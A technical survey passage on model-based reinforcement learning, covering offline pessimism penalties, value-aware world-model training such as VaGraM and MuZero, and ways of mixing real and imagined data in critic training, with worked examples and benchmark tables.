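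### Learning from images

To learn from images, Yu and colleagues trained a recurrent model on the recorded images and ran COMBO on its latent states. They compared it with LOMPO, a latent-space method that uses uncertainty estimates, and with a latent version of MBPO without pessimism. The table shows normalised scores for the walking task, which used three seeds, and success rates for opening a door.

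| Task and dataset | COMBO | LOMPO | Latent MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed | 69.2 | 66.9 | 59.8 |
| Walker, medium | 57.7 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 76.4 | 78.9 | 47.3 |
| Walker, expert | 61.1 | 55.6 | 13.2 |
| Door, medium-expert | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Door, expert | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |

Pessimism helped most on the datasets with expert behaviour. Expert data contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them has little evidence about what follows a bad action. On the medium dataset, the method without pessimism did slightly better than the other two. Dreamer 4 places its penalty on the actor and leaves the imagined rewards unchanged.

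### D4RL scores from 2020 to 2026

In Kidambi and colleagues' 2020 comparison, MOReL averaged 64.4 over the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets and MOPO averaged 36.6. In Ni and colleagues' 2026 conference paper, MOPO averaged 70.3. Dataset versions, implementations and tuning can affect these scores, so a method's average in one paper shows little about its rank in another. The table below uses only Ni and colleagues' figures, which don't include MOReL.

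| Method | Where the pessimism enters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO (2020) | Predicted rewards | 70.3 |
| COMBO (2021) | Critic's loss | 66.8 |
| EDAC (2021), model-free | Lowest of several critics | 76.0 |
| RAMBO (2022) | Model's training | 68.9 |
| MOBILE (2023) | Critic's targets | 80.0 |
| VIPO (2025) | Model's training, using inconsistent value estimates | 83.6 |
| NEUBAY (2025) | No penalty | 80.1 |

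*VIPO* (2025) had the highest average of the methods compared, and it mainly changes how the model learns. It leads MOBILE, which is two years older, by only 3.6 points. By comparison, NEUBAY's score on Walker2d medium had a standard deviation of 23 across six seeds. COMBO and RAMBO now rank below MOPO, although each originally reported better results than earlier methods. We can't tell from these averages which form of pessimism is best, and scores at this level leave little room to distinguish new methods.

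VIPO also leads on NeoRL, averaging 73.3 to NEUBAY's 64.7. The data in this benchmark come from more deterministic policies and cover fewer states.

### Choosing the penalty without real experience

Pessimism lowers values in unfamiliar regions below the predicted returns, and often below the real ones. The right size of this reduction is difficult to choose offline. In the earlier choice between a familiar alternative worth 8 and an unfamiliar region that seems to be worth 10, suppose the model's uncertainty is 0.25 on every step in that region. The penalised value is then $10 - 2.5\lambda$, so the actor goes to the unfamiliar region if $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and chooses the familiar alternative if it is above 0.8. The dataset can't show which choice is better because it contains no rewards from the unfamiliar region.

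In benchmark studies, researchers commonly avoid this problem by testing several settings in the real environment and reporting the best. Ni and colleagues do this too, and note that it is common among the methods they compare. A truly offline agent can't do this, and Yu and colleagues point out that it contradicts the aim of offline learning.

COMBO chooses the setting that minimizes the average value of imagined state-action pairs minus that of recorded pairs. This rule uses only offline data and guards against overestimation, but it can't reliably detect excessive pessimism, which also lowers the difference.

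The best penalty also varies between datasets. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY, its score rose from 20.8 to 35.9 on a task where a robotic hand learns to manipulate a pen from human demonstrations. But in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, even the weakest penalty lowered the average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four tasks where NEUBAY had any success.

### Averaging over models instead

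Ni and colleagues question whether an offline agent should prepare for the worst model at all. Their alternative is Bayesian. It assigns probabilities to the models that could explain the data and maximises the average return:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[ J(\pi, m) \right] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \max_\pi \min_m J(\pi, m).$$

Here $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. Since the agent doesn't know which model is right, it benefits from a policy that adapts its actions to what has happened so far.

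They illustrate this with two slot machines and a dataset that covers only the first, which pays out half the time. With a strong enough penalty, an agent always plays the first machine, however good the other is. Once deployed, a Bayesian agent briefly tries the unknown machine, then keeps playing whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the pessimistic agent if the unknown machine is worse, and much more if that machine is better.

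For example, suppose the agent has 100 plays and the unknown machine is equally likely to pay 1 on 10% or 90% of plays. If ten tries are enough to tell which, the agent expects to earn $10 \times 0.1 + 90 \times 0.5 = 46$ with a bad machine and 90 with a good one. The correct Bayesian value before the first play is the average, 68, although the expected return for the actual machine is either 46 or 90. The pessimistic agent expects 50. If the agent's probabilities are wrong, the value can be too high even as an average.

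NEUBAY approximates the possible models with an ensemble and uses one of its networks throughout each rollout. The actor and critic receive the whole history of the episode. To keep long rollouts usable, NEUBAY also normalises the features inside each network. Without this normalisation, predictions on HalfCheetah medium-expert diverged after about ten steps. NEUBAY still accounts for uncertainty by ending rollouts when the ensemble's networks disagree.

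Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and describe it as competitive with the leading pessimistic methods. It had the highest average score on seven datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Its average on each of the four benchmark groups was lower than that of the best competing model-based method, but the gap depended strongly on the data. It was 3.5 points on D4RL locomotion and 36.1 on AntMaze.

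| Kind of dataset | Datasets where NEUBAY was among the best |
|---|---|
| Low-quality behaviour | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

The ablations give mixed support to the Bayesian explanation. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered the D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 65.9. Removing the agent's access to its history lowered that average to 75.8, but slightly raised the NeoRL average, from 64.7 to 66.8. Adapting during an episode therefore can't explain all of NEUBAY's performance.

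The method also still needs tuning without the penalty. Ni and colleagues chose the learning rate of the history-encoding networks and the share of real data in the actor's and critic's training separately for each dataset. They recommend using 50% to 95% real data, whereas many pessimistic methods use 5%. They suggest that designers can restore the uncertainty penalty for safety-critical uses.

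## Training the world model for accurate values

Penalties, filters and shorter rollouts limit how much a model's errors harm the critic. Designers can also train the model to make fewer of the errors that affect values. A model trained only to predict states may use much of its capacity on details that don't affect the return and miss small ones that do, like the bullets in Space Invaders. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch.

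Suppose a robot observes its height and the brightness of a flickering lamp. Its critic has correctly learned that a state's value is 10 times the height. Two models make different errors when predicting the next state.

| Model | Error in height | Error in brightness | Squared prediction error | Error in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects model A because its squared error is 25 times smaller than model B's. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, model A shifts the critic's target by 0.9, while model B leaves it unchanged.

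### Penalising errors in the target

Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, penalises a model for the difference it makes to the critic's target. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its loss for a stored transition $(s,a,s')$ as

$$\left( V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}' \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[ V(\hat{s}') \right] \right)^2,$$

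where $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution over next states. In the example, this loss is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. It covers only the predicted states, so the agent still needs a known reward function or a separately trained reward predictor.

The loss requires a value function, but the agent doesn't have an accurate one when it starts to learn. The 2017 version therefore minimizes the loss for the worst function in a set, which is difficult to compute for neural networks. In 2018, Farahmand replaced the worst function with the current critic. His version, IterVAML, alternates between fitting the model with the latest critic and updating the critic with the latest model. Farahmand proved error bounds for both steps but didn't test whether these bounds were enough for the algorithm to work well in practice.

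### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when a model is good enough for learning accurate values. A Bellman update takes any function of the state and computes the right-hand side of a policy's Bellman equation, with that function in place of the value function. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

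For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 2 and 8. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, gives the same update as an accurate model, even though it gets every transition wrong. But if the critic later raises the better state's value from 8 to 10, the correct average becomes 6, while the model still gives 5.

Larger sets of policies and functions therefore leave fewer equivalent models. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies. If the critic is a linear combination of fixed features, the model only has to predict the expected next value of each feature. With 10 states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers. If the model must match the updates for all policies and for any critic built from three independent features, up to 140 of those numbers remain free, by Grimm and colleagues' bound.

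"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" proves that the model that best predicts states may not be value equivalent, even if the network could represent one that is. The paper also reports experiments on three small tasks, using models with limited capacity trained on data from random actions. Value-equivalent models were generally better for planning than models trained to predict states, especially when capacity was most limited.

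### MuZero's model

MuZero is the best-known agent that trains its model in this way. One network encodes the current observation as a latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward, while a third predicts a policy and a value from each latent state. During training, MuZero encodes the first state of a real sequence and runs the model forward with the actions that the agent actually took. At each step, the loss compares:

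- the predicted reward with the real one
- the predicted policy with how often MuZero's search tried each action
- the predicted value with the next $n$ real rewards plus the search's value estimate $n$ steps later.

This loss doesn't require the latent state to reproduce observations. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of this loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the data. But the result doesn't cover the better policies that the agent uses its model to look for.

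He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero's learned model evaluates other policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the discounted rewards that the models predicted for sequences of actions with the real ones.

Even for the policy that had collected the data, the error was close to zero for short sequences but grew as they got longer. It was also larger for sequences that this policy was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training had large errors for the same agent's later, better policies. Such errors can make a model exploitable if they reverse the ranking of two policies. More importantly for MuZero, if the model underestimates the value of a good policy, searching deeper won't help the agent find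 it.

MuZero's search normally favours the actions that its learned policy prefers. He et al. removed this preference and replaced the value estimates in the search with random rollouts in the model, so that the result depended on the model alone. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true simulator. With the preference restored, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning in the simulator did, and it didn't improve on the policy in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the preference kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model's errors were smaller, which may explain why it helps.

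These results show that training a model for value equivalence doesn't guarantee that the model will be value equivalent. He and colleagues didn't test a model trained to predict observations, so we don't know whether one would have done better. They suggest that it might generalise better from little data, since observations provide more information to learn from than rewards and values do.

### When the critic is wrong

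IterVAML uses the critic's values at predicted states, and early in training these values may be hallucinated. If the real next state is worth 5 and the critic happens to output 5 for an impossible state, the model can predict the impossible state without penalty. After a few critic updates, the critic might output 20 for that state, and the model can get stuck far from the correct prediction.

Voelcker and colleagues reproduced this failure on a pendulum task. They saved a series of critics from a Soft Actor-Critic run and trained models against each in turn. With IterVAML's loss, a small neural network fitted the first critic well, but when the critic changed, it rapidly diverged and predicted states the pendulum could not reach. A linear model remained stable.

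Their alternative, VaGraM, uses the critic's slope at the real next state, where the critic has had data to learn from. For a small prediction error,

$$V(\hat{s}') - V(s') \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial s'_i} \left( \hat{s}'_i - s'_i \right).$$

Squaring this sum would let large errors cancel out. With slopes of 10 and 5, errors of 1 and −2 give $10 - 10 = 0$. VaGraM therefore squares each term before adding them up:

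$$L = \sum_i \left( \frac{\partial V}{\partial s'_i} \right)^2 \left( \hat{s}'_i - s'_i \right)^2 .$$

In the lamp example, the weight is 100 for height and 0 for brightness. The same errors now give a loss of 200.

Voelcker and colleagues put this loss into MBPO and tested it on Hopper, with 16 runs per setting. MBPO's usual networks have four hidden layers of 200 units, and at that size the new loss made no difference. With two layers of 64 units, the standard model couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly, while VaGraM performed almost as well as before. Part of this gain came from having VaGraM's model predict a single next state instead of a distribution. The standard model also improved with that change, but VaGraM still did consistently better.

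In a second test, they added irrelevant numbers to the robot's observations. These numbers changed according to rules that are hard for neural networks to learn. With five such numbers, both methods performed well. With 15, VaGraM earned much more reward than the other method. With 20, neither could balance the robot consistently, because the critic didn't have enough data to learn which numbers mattered.

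VaGraM performs less well on standard tasks. After correcting a bug in their original experiments, Voelcker and colleagues found that it matched MBPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but was unstable on Ant, where the critic's slopes varied sharply between data points. Normalisation fixed the instability on Ant but lowered performance on the other two tasks. The evidence favours VaGraM mainly when the model is too small for the task or many observations are irrelevant.

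The loss also remains circular. If the critic hasn't learned that a feature matters, its slope for that feature is close to zero, so the loss barely penalizes the model for predicting it badly. A critic trained on this model's output may then never learn that the feature matters. To prevent this, Voelcker and colleagues first trained the critic on real transitions alone, then gradually raised the share of imagined data, reaching 95% after 40,000 real steps.

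### Models that predict at random

The loss can also be wrong when the critic is right. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show this for models that sample their next state at random. In practice, the agent often compares the value of one sampled state with the value of the real next state. The expected loss is then

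$$\left( \text{difference between the average values} \right)^2 + \text{variance of the model's values} + \text{constant}.$$

The middle term favors a model that is less random than the environment. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 8 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 2 with probability 0.3, so the correct average is 6.2.

| Model's probability of the better state | Average next value | Expected loss | Loss minus model variance |
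|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | 6.2 | 15.12 | 7.56 |
| 1 | 8 | 10.80 | 10.80 |

The uncorrected loss is lowest for the model that always predicts the better state, and that model makes the critic's targets too high. Subtracting the model's variance from the loss gives the correct model the lowest loss. The agent can estimate this variance by drawing several samples.

MuZero also trains the critic with the same loss, which causes a further problem when the model is random. This loss moves the value of an imagined state towards a target computed from the real state, even when the two states differ by chance. In the example, if the agent can reach the two states only through this action, both end up with a value of 6.2, even with a perfect model. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary temporal-difference loss for the critic.

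Neither bias affects a deterministic model like MuZero's. Under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can give the correct expected values in a stochastic environment, though the proof doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

On 1,000 small artificial problems with a fixed policy and known rewards, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values unless the environment was almost deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also tested agents on seven humanoid and dog tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks but had less effect on the dog tasks. The best humanoid results came from a deterministic model with IterVAML's loss, which needs no correction.

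IterVAML was also stable in these experiments, unlike in the 2022 tests. The newer agents predict latent states instead of observations. To perform above a trivial level on the humanoid tasks, they needed an additional loss that trains the model to predict the encoding of the next real state. Such a loss lets a model learn useful transitions before the critic is accurate.

### Measuring the errors that matter

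In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) examined whether errors in relevant features predict how well an agent can plan. In their grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers in the state matter for this task, and the other six are distractions. The researchers built 48 models by adding noise to the true transitions, varying the amount separately for relevant and irrelevant features, and trained seven more on data.

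Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total prediction error and planning success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. The correlation between error in the relevant features and success was −0.84. Two of the artificial models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 but succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes, respectively. The first had noise only in irrelevant features, while most of the second's error was in relevant ones.

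The design of the experiment largely guarantees this result. The planner uses only the relevant features and scores predicted states with the exact optimal values, so errors in other features can't affect it. Which features are relevant also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues made a previously irrelevant colour determine which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with noise in that colour fell from 97% to 82%.

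The seven trained models are closer to what an agent would use, and neither measure ranked them reliably. The model that saw only the relevant features had the smallest relevant error but succeeded in only 4% of episodes, because its predictions drifted away from its training data. Giving relevant features more weight in training lowered success from 75% to 35%. A similar idea had helped VaGraM on Hopper, but VaGraM's weights vary from state to state, while these were fixed for each feature. Neither paper tests whether this explains the difference in results.

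Small average errors can also hide a failure to predict a rare event. A separate model was trained on random behaviour, in which the agent picked up the key so rarely that the model never learned to predict this step. The model's average errors were small, but the agent never reached the goal.

On the 48 artificial models, the squared error in the optimal value predicted success as well as the relevant error did, with a correlation of −0.98. But computing this error requires the exact optimal values, which an agent doesn't have. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate each feature's relevance from a learned model and value function. Their estimates put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant features, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error.

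## Returning real rewards to the critic

Even a model trained with the critic in mind makes errors, and a critic that learns only from predicted rewards can't detect them. An agent can therefore include recorded rewards in the critic's targets too. These rewards are correct, but they came from the actions of earlier policies, and the critic has to evaluate the current policy.

### How much mixing corrects

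Suppose a state always leads back to itself. The real reward is 0 on every step, the model predicts 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If a share $b$ of the critic's updates use real transitions and the rest use imagined ones, the average target is

$$b\,(0 + 0.9V) + (1-b)(1 + 0.9V) = (1-b) + 0.9V .$$

The critic stops changing when $V$ equals this target, so it settles at

$$V = \frac{1-b}{1-0.9} .$$

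The correct value is 0 in every row of this table.

| Share of real updates | Learned value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Learned value, $\gamma = 0.997$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 333 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 317 |
| 50% | 5 | 167 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 17 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

MBPO with 5% real data corresponds to the second row. At DreamerV3's discount factor, more than 99.7% of the updates would have to be real to bring the error below 1.

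If a fraction $b$ of the critic's updates use the real reward $r$ and the rest use the predicted reward $\hat{r}$, the error in the value is $(1-b)(\hat{r}-r)/(1-\gamma)$. Using more real updates reduces $1-b$, and refitting the model on new data reduces $\hat{r}-r$. For example, with $r=0$, $\gamma=0.9$ and half the updates real, lowering the predicted reward from 1 to 0.2 makes the value settle at 1 instead of 5. If the prediction doesn't improve, the error remains however long the agent trains.

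Here $b$ is the share of real data at each state and action, not in the whole batch. If half of a batch is real but none of the real data comes from this state, $b$ is 0 there and the critic learns the full 10.

### DreamerV3's loss on replayed sequences

DreamerV3's extra critic loss on replayed sequences, which has a weight of 0.3, uses this target for a recorded state:

$$R^{\text{replay}}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \left[ (1-\lambda)\, R^{\text{imagined}}_{t+1} + \lambda R^{\text{replay}}_{t+1} \right].$$

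Here $r_t$ is the recorded reward, and $c_t$ is 1 if the recorded episode continued and 0 if it ended. $R^{\text{imagined}}_{t+1}$ is the lambda-return of an imagined rollout that starts from the next recorded state. The recorded rewards cover the sequence itself, and the imagined returns estimate what follows.

DreamerV3 uses imagined returns here because an older actor chose the recorded actions. Suppose that actor took an action with a reward of 0 in some state, and the current actor would take one with a reward of 1. The recorded reward is correct for the old action but wrong for the current policy. DreamerV3's critic estimates the value of a state, not of an action, so it can't give the two actions different values. The imagined returns follow the current actor, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.997$, a recorded reward 13 steps after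 the first still has about half its weight.

The imagined returns also bring predicted rewards back into the target. In the one-state loop, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and one-step returns ($\lambda = 0$), the imagined return is $1 + 0.9V$. The replay target is then

$$0 + 0.9\,(1 + 0.9V) = 0.9 + 0.81V .$$

A critic trained on this target alone would settle at about 4.7 instead of 0, although every recorded reward is correct. If it trains on both losses, with weights of 1 and 0.3, it settles at about 8.1. The replay loss therefore removes about a fifth of the error in this example.

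Returning real rewards to the critic helps the actor less. Morihira and colleagues explain that the actor learns only from imagined sequences. The predicted rewards in each rollout go directly into the actor's returns, so even with an exact critic, the actor could still prefer an action whose immediate reward the model overestimates.

### A small share of imagined data

An action-value critic can learn from an old action without confusing it with a new one, but its target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, depends on the action $a'$ that the current actor chooses at the next state. If the replay buffer contains no transition with that action in that state, no update trains $Q(s',a')$ against a reward. Edge-of-reach states cause the same kind of error in short rollouts, but here the error arises without imagined data.

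In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured this error in TD3, a model-free actor-critic method, while it learned to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside 5% of the real transitions for validation. They then reset the simulator to each validation state, let the current actor choose an action, and computed the critic's loss on the true outcome. The loss was higher on validation transitions than on training transitions, and higher still for the current actor's actions. The critic also overestimated more when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per real step instead of one, even though its targets used the lower of two critics' estimates.

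MAD-TD builds on TD3 and replaces only 5% of each batch with imagined transitions, or about 26 in a batch of 512. Each imagined transition keeps the recorded state but uses the current actor's action, and the world model supplies the reward and next state.

A small change to the one-state loop shows why so few can be enough. Suppose there are two actions, both with a real reward of 0. The buffer contains only the first, but the actor prefers the second, whose value starts at 5. Updates on real data give the first action a value of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and never change the second. If the model predicts a reward of 0.1 for the second action, updates on imagined data lower its value to $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, and the first action's value falls to 0.9.

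With values in a table, a 1% share of imagined transitions would lead to the same result, only more slowly. No real transitions include the second action, so the model alone determines its value, and the 95% of the data that is real can't correct the model's error there. The method helps if the model's error does less damage than the critic's own guess, as it does here.

In Voelcker and colleagues' experiments, the imagined data closed the gap between the current actor's actions and the validation transitions. The early overestimation also disappeared on all the humanoid and dog tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. On the dog tasks, TD3 without imagined data stagnated or got worse as the number of updates per step rose, while MAD-TD improved or stayed about the same. The researchers ran 10 seeds per task and switched off planning in this comparison, so better action selection at run time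 can't explain the difference. Both versions used features learned with the world model, so TD3 still relied on the model even without imagined data.

Two further tests support the explanation. When Voelcker and colleagues had the model simulate random actions instead of the current actor's, performance fell almost to the level without imagined data, so the benefit came from filling in particular missing actions rather than from having more data. Performance also fell steadily as they made the model smaller, though a model with 64 hidden units still helped a little.

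Raising the share of imagined data well above 5% did not improve performance by a statistically significant amount, and large shares made it worse. Voelcker and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had learned to exploit the model. The result also fits the mixing calculation, since more imagined data reduce $b$ for actions the buffer covers.

MAD-TD barely benefited from periodically resetting its networks, whereas BRO, a model-free method designed for many updates per step, performed poorly without resets. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil attributed MBPO's benefit from resets to plasticity loss, but Voelcker and colleagues' result suggests that wrong values for unseen actions cause some of the problems that resets fix. They don't rule out plasticity loss in other environments or with other networks.

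MAD-TD's design limits it in two ways. Its imagined transitions start only from states that earlier policies visited, so it can't prepare the critic for states that only the new policy would reach. It also learned more slowly on robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, where the difficulty is finding any reward at all.

### Cancelling the model's error

Mixing averages correct targets with incorrect ones. The agent can also use real samples to measure the error in the model's targets and subtract it. Rakhsha and colleagues proposed this kind of model correction in 2022.

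The idea in its simplest form is to compare the two targets in every state, using the current values $V_k$ for both:

$$\Delta_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V_k(s') \,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\, \hat{r} + \gamma V_k(\hat{s}') \,\right].$$

The agent adds $\Delta_k(s)$ to the predicted reward in each state and solves the corrected model for new values, $V_{k+1}$. In the one-state loop, the real and predicted next states are the same, so $\Delta$ is the real reward minus the predicted reward, $0 - 1 = -1$. The corrected reward is 0, and the critic learns the correct value of 0 in one round.

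If the predicted transitions are also wrong, the correction depends on the values, so the agent has to repeat the process. Once $V_{k+1}$ equals $V_k$, the model's terms cancel out, leaving the Bellman equation of the real environment. If the values converge, they are therefore the true values, even if the model is wrong.

Whether it settles depends on the model. Subtracting the real Bellman equation from the corrected one gives

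$$\max_s \left| V_{k+1}(s) - V(s) \right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s \left| V_k(s) - V(s) \right|,$$

where $\epsilon_T$ is the transition error from the simulation lemma. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, each round leaves at most 18% of the error. Repeated Bellman updates with the true transitions can leave as much as 90%, so an accurate model speeds up learning considerably. With $\epsilon_T = 0.2$, the factor is 1.8, and the bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks. At $\gamma = 0.997$, the guarantee requires $\epsilon_T$ to be below about 0.003. The reward error doesn't appear in the bound because the correction removes it in the first round.

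This calculation assumes that the agent knows the real average target in every state, for the actions the current policy takes. In practice, it has to estimate that average from samples, and any lasting error in the estimate acts like an error in the reward. The agent has no samples for the action that MAD-TD's buffer never contained. A neural network could learn $\Delta$ and extrapolate it to such actions, but the extrapolation could be as wrong as the model's.

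### Recorded transitions first, then imagined ones

An agent can also use the two kinds of data one after the other. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DexWAC*, do this with a model for robot hands that combines an actor, a world model and a critic. Training has three stages:

1. All three components learn from 800 expert demonstrations of eight simulated tasks. The actor imitates the experts, and the critic learns from one-step targets computed on the recordings.
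2. The actor attempts each task 50 times. The world model and the critic then train on these 400 recordings and the demonstrations, so the critic also sees failures.
3. The world model stays fixed and generates short rollouts from recorded states. The critic continues training on the predicted rewards, and the agent uses it to improve its behaviour.

Each "step" is a sequence of 16 actions, and the world model predicts only the state after the last action. Imagined rollouts last two such steps. Following DreamSmooth, Liu and colleagues smoothed the rewards in the recordings by spreading the reward for a success over up to 48 preceding time steps.

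A critic trained in this order starts the third stage with values learned from recorded outcomes. When the agent trains it to rank candidate actions, the value at the end of a rollout has a weight of about 0.73 in the first state's target, so the recorded outcomes still affect that target. But their influence fades, unlike that of real data in a constant mixture. In the one-state loop, a critic that starts at the correct value of 0 and learns only from imagined rewards reaches 1 after one full round of updates, 6.5 after ten and almost 10 after fifty. Liu and colleagues report results after only 500 updates with a very low learning rate.

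They compared two ways of using the critic. One trains the actor with PPO on imagined rollouts, adding a loss that keeps its actions close to the expert's. The other leaves the actor unchanged, samples 32 candidate action sequences and executes the one the critic rates highest. Each version made 1,200 attempts across the eight tasks.

| Version | Success rate | Two-handed tasks only |
|---|---|---|
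| After the first stage | 65.5% | 47.8% |
| PPO in imagination | 67.8% | 52.9% |
| Best of 32 candidates | 66.6% | 51.3% |

PPO's gain amounts to 27 more successes in 1,200 attempts. The gain appeared with all three evaluation seeds, but these seeds varied the test episodes, not the training, so they don't show whether another training run would also improve. Choosing among candidates did worse than the original actor on one of the three seeds. Liu and colleagues also tested DexWAC on physical robots, but without the imagined stage.

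They warn that further training in imagination doesn't necessarily help, because the policy or critic may increasingly exploit errors in the model. They consider this especially serious when the agent picks the best of many candidates, since the highest estimate is often an overestimate. When they applied the original optimisation settings of another method, VLA-MBPO, the policy collapsed. They blame accumulated errors in the world model, particularly in its predictions of contact.

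The ablations concern the first stage. Liu and colleagues removed one training objective at a time and measured how well the imitating actor performed. RoboTwin 2.0 is a separate benchmark of 50 two-handed tasks.

| Objective removed | Eight hand tasks | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 88.1% |
| World prediction | 65.5% | 82.8% |
| Reward and continuation | 66.3% | Not tested |
| Critic | 60.8% | 87.4% |

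The critic made the largest difference on the hand tasks, even though it played no part in choosing actions. Liu and colleagues think this is because training it makes the shared features pick up differences between states that matter for success, such as small changes in how an object sits in the hand. These results support training the critic alongside the actor, but they don't show that its values are accurate. They also don't test whether the order of recorded and imagined data matters, which would require a critic trained on only one kind, or on both at once.

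IQL, an offline method that learns from recorded data alone, without imagined transitions, lowered success from 68.0% to 54.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to action values that are unstable because the recordings cover few of the possible actions and small differences in an action can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

### Wrong values from real rewards

TD-MPC2 offers a more direct test because it learns from stored real rewards, yet Lin and colleagues found large overestimates in its critic. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) repeated this measurement on Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions has to run. The critic again overestimated values early in training, though by less, and underestimated them by the end. They conclude that the causes may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

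Both groups point to the mismatch between the learned policy, which the critic evaluates, and the planner, which fills the replay buffer. The two behave very differently on Dog Run, where the trained agent scored 358 with its planner and 89 with the learned policy alone. BMPC, a variant that trains its policy to imitate the planner, had smaller value errors than TD-MPC2, which fits this explanation, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

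A critic that is accurate for one policy can also make large errors on others. When Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 without its planner, the critic's errors were small, but the agent performed worse. They then used this critic to evaluate episodes from BMPC's much stronger policy. It gave nearly the same value to all of them, far below their real returns. A critic trained with the planner also underestimated these episodes, but by less, especially on those with lower returns. The agent trained without the planner had probably never encountered the behaviour that earns high rewards, so its buffer held no rewards that could teach the critic the value of that behaviour.
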